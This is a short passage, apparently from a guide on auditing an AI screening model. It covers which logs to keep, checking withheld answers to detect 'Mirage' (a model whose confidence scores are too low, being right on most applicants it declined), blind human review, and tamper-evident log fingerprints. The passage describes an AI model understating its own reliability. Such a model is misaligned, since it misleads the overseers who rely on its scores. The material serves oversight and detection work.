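| Calibration cases, paired test results and the name of whoever approved each threshold | Why the threshold has its value |
| A random sample of answered cases, checked by people | Whether confident errors are increasing |

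The withheld answers matter most for detecting Mirage. If people later find that the model was right about 93% of the applicants it declined at a confidence of 0.6, its confidence scores were too low, whatever the cause. Reviewers should decide before they see the withheld answer, or their decisions will tend to agree with it.

These logs contain personal data and scores that could help someone copy the model, so the provider should keep them inside its system and give examiners supervised access. It can also send the auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. If anyone later alters an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.
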